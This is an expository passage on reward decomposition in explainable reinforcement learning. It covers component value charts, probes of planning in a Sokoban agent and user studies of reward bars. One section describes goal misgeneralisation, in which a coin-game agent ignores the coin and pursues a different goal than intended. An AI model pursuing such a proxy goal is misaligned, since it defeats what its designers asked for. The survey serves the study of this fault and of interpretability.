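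A difference between the belief map and a simulation isn't always a learning error. In the cartpole task, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the same starting point always leads to the same run. But the agent observed only which of 162 coarse states it was in, and each state covered many exact situations. Its belief map therefore spread over many futures, while the simulation showed a single path.

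Belief maps can be large. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair has a map with an entry for every pair, so the full table has 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to estimate the maps and found the results informative, but the guarantee of consistency doesn't apply because the networks start from random weights. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown that splitting by future states works in complex environments. drQ keeps only one number per component for each action, so it doesn't show the route the agent expects to take, but it is much easier to learn.

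### Fitting components to a finished policy

If the designer still has the reward code, it is possible to learn component values for a policy that has already finished training. The update is the usual one, with the next action taken from the fixed policy:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α ( r_c + γ Q_c(s′,π(s′)) ).

Estimating the components from new runs of the agent doesn't contradict Yau and colleagues, because it doesn't extract them from old totals. It is also easier than learning them during training, since the policy no longer changes. With enough data on every action, the estimated values will match the rewards the policy collects.

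But values fitted afterwards won't necessarily match what the agent predicted. Suppose two cars both swerve around the barrel. The first has correct crash values of −1 for swerving and −5 for holding straight. The second has seen too few near misses and has learned −1 and −20. If the cars choose the same actions everywhere, values fitted afterwards will give both a crash bar of +4, although the values the second car used to decide give a bar of +19.

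The difference would matter if a shortcut made holding straight worth 5 points more. The first car's preference for swerving would go from +2 to −3, so it would take the shortcut. The second car's preference would fall only from +17 to +12, so it would still swerve. An engineer can detect an error in the second car because its original total for holding straight is −12, while the fitted components add up to 3, but the gap of 15 doesn't show which component caused it.

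The simulations in *TalkToAgent* have the same limit. They run an actor that SAC trained on the total reward, and they don't use SAC's critic, which never learned separate values for the two tanks. The charts can show that the first tank's level gets worse while the second tank's improves, but not that the critic predicted this trade-off. This approach avoids retraining the agent, which is the paper's stated reason for choosing it.

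A simulated chart must also apply the discount factor, γ, that the agent used in training. In the tank system, γ is 0.9 and each step lasts 20 seconds, so an error ten minutes from now counts for about 4% as much as an error now. Without discounting, the chart would make distant errors look far more important than they were in training.

### The computation behind the predictions

A network outputs the component values. A crash value of −5 may depend on the barrel's position, on a shadow that always appears beside barrels, or on several intermediate calculations. The chart looks the same in each case. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity and change it to tell these cases apart.

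In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban planned its moves, even though it had no built-in model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it.

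Probes given the agent's activity did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the activity probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether the routes affected the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, and the agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activity at a few squares, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

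| Intervention | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Redirecting a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The patterns from trained probes worked much more often at every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these internal routes to decide where to go.

Component values for the same agent might show that moving left leads to more reward from boxes on targets, but not whether the network had worked out a route or had only learned that similar positions tend to go well. The probes don't show how much reward the agent expects, or how it weighs one kind against another. They also take more preparation, because researchers have to guess in advance which facts the network might represent. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary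 environments.

### The named reward and the learned goal

A chart can pass the rollout test in every training level and still mislead in a new one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent received a reward only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal than its designer intended.

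Suppose such an agent had learned a separate value for a coin reward of 10. In the training levels, its network could predict this reward from the distance to the end of the level. If the coin then moved, the network might still predict almost 10 for running to the end, and the chart would show a tall bar labelled "coin" for an action that leads to no coin. The chart would be faithful to the choice rule, since the agent would be choosing by that number, but the label would not show that the prediction depends on the distance to the end of the level.

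A rollout test in the new level would measure a coin reward of 0 and expose the error. Component values fitted to the agent's behaviour in that level would also be 0. These values would be correct, but they would not explain why the agent runs to the end, since the designer never gave a reward for reaching it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally explains why ordinary training can leave this fault in place. If situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal is almost optimal on average. For example, if the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. The agent's regret is large in the rare levels,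 so training then has to correct it. The paper proves that this protects against the fault even when the minimisation is only approximate.

The same rarity affects the rollout test. An engineer who samples test states from ordinary play will almost never see a level where the coin is far from the end, so the engineer has to add such levels deliberately.

An agent's behaviour can depend on its earlier training as well as its latest reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes. Some agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and others learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that the agents had never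 seen.

The agents' choices in these new mazes were far from random. Brown and Young used part of the results to score each object for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Agents trained in two stages also kept some preference for the features of their first goal, even when the second reward did not depend on those features.

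Two of these agents could therefore have the same final reward, and the same name for it, and still prefer different objects. A component called "red cross" wouldn't show whether the agent was drawn to the colour, the shape, or something left over from its first task. The mazes are deliberately simple, and these effects may be stronger or weaker in larger systems. But Brown and Young could measure the preferences only by putting agents in mazes where the possible goals were in different places, and a developer with a chart of component values would have to do the same.

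## Whether the explanations help people

Even an accurate chart is useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from it, and few researchers check whether they do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included user studies. Experiments on reward decomposition also differ in what they measure. In some, participants describe how an agent works or what it prioritizes, while in others they predict its next action or rate how confident they feel. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others.

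### Describing how an agent works

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the tank had to attack something in one of four quarters of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side took damage.

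Participants first predicted the tank's target and then saw what it did. One group received no explanation. The others saw saliency maps (heat maps of the objects that influenced the agent's values), reward bars, or both. The 24 reward bars showed six component values for each of the four possible attacks. The display had no RDX or MSX, so people had to compare the actions themselves.

At the end, the participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added or subtracted a few points for finer details and mistakes.

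Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). The longer report, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), includes the sums of squares for this test, which imply a gap of about 23 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation.

People who saw only reward bars didn't score significantly higher than people who saw no explanation. But when Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, those who saw bars scored roughly 0.46 standard deviations higher (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a difference of roughly 0.31 standard deviations (p = 0.086). With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 0.46 standard deviation effect from bars alone.

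The scores may also overstate how much the bars helped. The tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and a quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars. The group with both explanations also had four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps had one, so the extra maps may explain part of the first group's lead.

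The bars took effort to use. People who saw them reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, and the group that saw both bars and saliency maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant in this group found it confusing to work out the main factor behind the tank's moves. An MSX would have reduced the number of bars, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would have made the task easier.

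### Predicting the next action

The prediction results were much less consistent. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, no group was reliably the best, and no group improved with practice. Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so the test measured whether earlier explanations helped them predict new decisions.

In three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations considered the tank's own health and which objects were enemies, added that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target. Yet participants' written descriptions earned credit for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets.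 A simple rule that is wrong in general can therefore predict a particular decision correctly when a better description of the agent does not.

The bars seemed to help most when an enemy tank was on the map. Many participants expected the agent to protect its friends from enemy tanks, but it ignored them unless there was no other enemy. People could see from the bars that none of the six reward components was for damaging a tank. In all three decisions with a tank on the map, the two groups with bars made the most accurate predictions. In the hardest of the three, only 19 people chose the right target, and about two-thirds of them had seen bars.

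In another decision, every participant who had seen only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health influenced its decision.

People who saw reward bars sometimes predicted an action by imagining what its bar chart would look like. Those who saw only bars did this about 3.5 times in 14 decisions, compared with once for those who saw only saliency maps. The bars-only group also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

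### Noticing a fault

The bars could reveal a fault in this experiment's agent. Its values included large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for many actions that attacked enemies, although after training it appeared never to attack friendly units unless it had no other choice. The penalties came from drSARSA, which had counted the agent's random attacks on friendly units during exploration, much as it counted the cliff-path robot's accidental falls.

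Only eight participants described this exaggerated fear, and all of them had seen the bars. They were about one in eight of the people who saw the bars. The rest either missed the fault, which was visible in the chart, or didn't mention it.

Participants who noticed the agent's apparent fear did not necessarily know that it was unfounded. One of the eight wrote that the AI seemed afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it could do itself a lot of damage. This comment describes what the agent predicted but doesn't address whether the prediction was correct. To check this, participants would have had to compare the predicted penalties with the ones the agent later received.

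A main purpose of XRL-DINE, the dashboard for self-adaptive software, is finding faults. Metzger, Laufer, Feit and Pohl evaluated it with users in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. The dashboard shows more than component values, so users performing well with it wouldn't show how much those values contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the dashboard with a version that leaves them out.

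### Inferring an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues asked people recruited online which reward components an agent prioritized. For each pair of components, such as speeding up and keeping right, participants chose one or said the agent was indifferent. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the highway agents and 159 for the Ms. Pac-Man agents.

The researchers varied how they chose the example situations and whether people saw reward bars. In half of the conditions, a program called HIGHLIGHTS selected situations where the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's expected return. The other conditions used random situations from the agent's play.

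The bars significantly improved accuracy for both random and selected situations. On the highway, the p-values were 0.014 for random situations and 0.018 for selected ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, both were below 0.001. Selecting the situations had a smaller effect. Without bars, selection improved accuracy in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. With bars, it made no significant overall difference in either game.

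HIGHLIGHTS may have helped more when an agent's priorities were close. The "Fast and Furious" highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. The shares of participants who identified these priorities correctly were:

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Blue ghost agent |
|---|---|---|
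| Random situations, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| Selected situations, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random situations with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Selected situations with bars | 55% | 31% |

On the highway, the bars seem to account for most of the improvement. For the blue ghost agent, people who saw selected situations did equally well with and without bars. These are only two cases, and the confidence intervals for many of the groups overlap.

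The conditions also differed in format, which makes the effect of the bars harder to isolate. People without bars watched short videos, people with bars saw still images, and no group saw still images without bars. The videos showed more of the agent's behaviour, so the still images alone seem unlikely to explain the better results, but the experiment can't rule this out.

The Ms. Pac-Man test also gave an advantage to people who saw the bars. The rewards alone didn't determine an agent's priorities, because a level has many more normal pills than ghosts. Septon and colleagues therefore decided on the correct answers by watching each agent play and examining its action values. The bars showed values from the same source, so a correct answer from someone who saw them partly shows that the person could read the chart. The bars covered only the chosen action, so people couldn't use them to explain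 why the agent rejected another one.

Because all of these agents learned with HRA, participants could identify an agent's priorities correctly and still misjudge the rewards it would collect. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well.

Reward bars don't show what the agent would do after each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) presents COViz, which shows the agent's chosen course next to the one it would have followed after a different action. In tests comparing COViz with reward decomposition, people were significantly better at understanding agents' preferences when the two were combined. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) report in an earlier version of the work that people did better with the combination than with either method alone.

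This makes sense, because the bars show why the agent prefers an action and COViz shows what the action leads to. However, the earlier comparison was between reward decomposition, the visual method and both together, so it shows the benefit of adding one explanation to another, but not how well people would have understood the agents without any explanation.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues asked a harder question in their 2025 study. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

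One explanation used Temporal Reward Decomposition to show the rewards that the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, in a chart and in words. This splits reward by time instead of by kind, so the result is only indirect evidence about component values. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
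|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over time | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the expected rewards, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. Guessing would give 25%. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus signs alone. To tell the others apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency shown. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have improved the results.

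Splitting the reward by kind would make this test much easier, but only because each agent had one goal and a bar labelled "dots" would give it away. A fairer test would use the same list of components for every agent, including events that earned that agent no reward in training. People would then have to infer the goal from how much of each component the agent expected.

### Confidence without understanding

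People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants were confident or very confident in 180 of 400 answers after seeing the expected rewards over time, but only about 37% of those 180 answers were correct. They also felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they identified far fewer goals with the descriptions.

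Towers and colleagues cite the experiments by Septon and colleagues as another case of poor performance with high confidence, but leave out the important result that reward bars improved accuracy in both games. The bars didn't produce a matching rise in confidence or satisfaction. In the highway game, these ratings were similar in all conditions. In Ms. Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 with bars, selected videos or both, and 4.93 with random videos. People who saw bars gave more correct answers than people who saw selected videos, but were no more satisfied.

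A chart with false values could make people more confident without improving their understanding. It gives named reasons and exact amounts, and it looks equally clear whether or not the amounts are correct. For example, a reader who sees the false crash bar of +19 for swerving around the barrel, instead of the correct +4, may feel more certain that the car swerved to avoid a crash. The reader would be right about that but would greatly overestimate how many points the swerve saves. Researchers could detect this mistake by asking the reader about the rewards the car will collect, but not by asking about its priorities.

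The reward bar experiments by Anderson and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues didn't test this danger, because neither gave another group corrected values for the same agent. Because of time constraints, Anderson and colleagues also didn't ask people how confident they were in their predictions.

A direct test could compare three groups. The first would see a chart of component values that researchers had checked against the agent's actual rewards. The second would see a chart with altered values but the same totals, so that it still favoured the same action. The third would see no chart. Everyone would predict which rewards the agent would collect and rate their confidence. If both charts raised confidence but only the accurate one improved predictions, people would be trusting the chart without being able to tell whether it was accurate.
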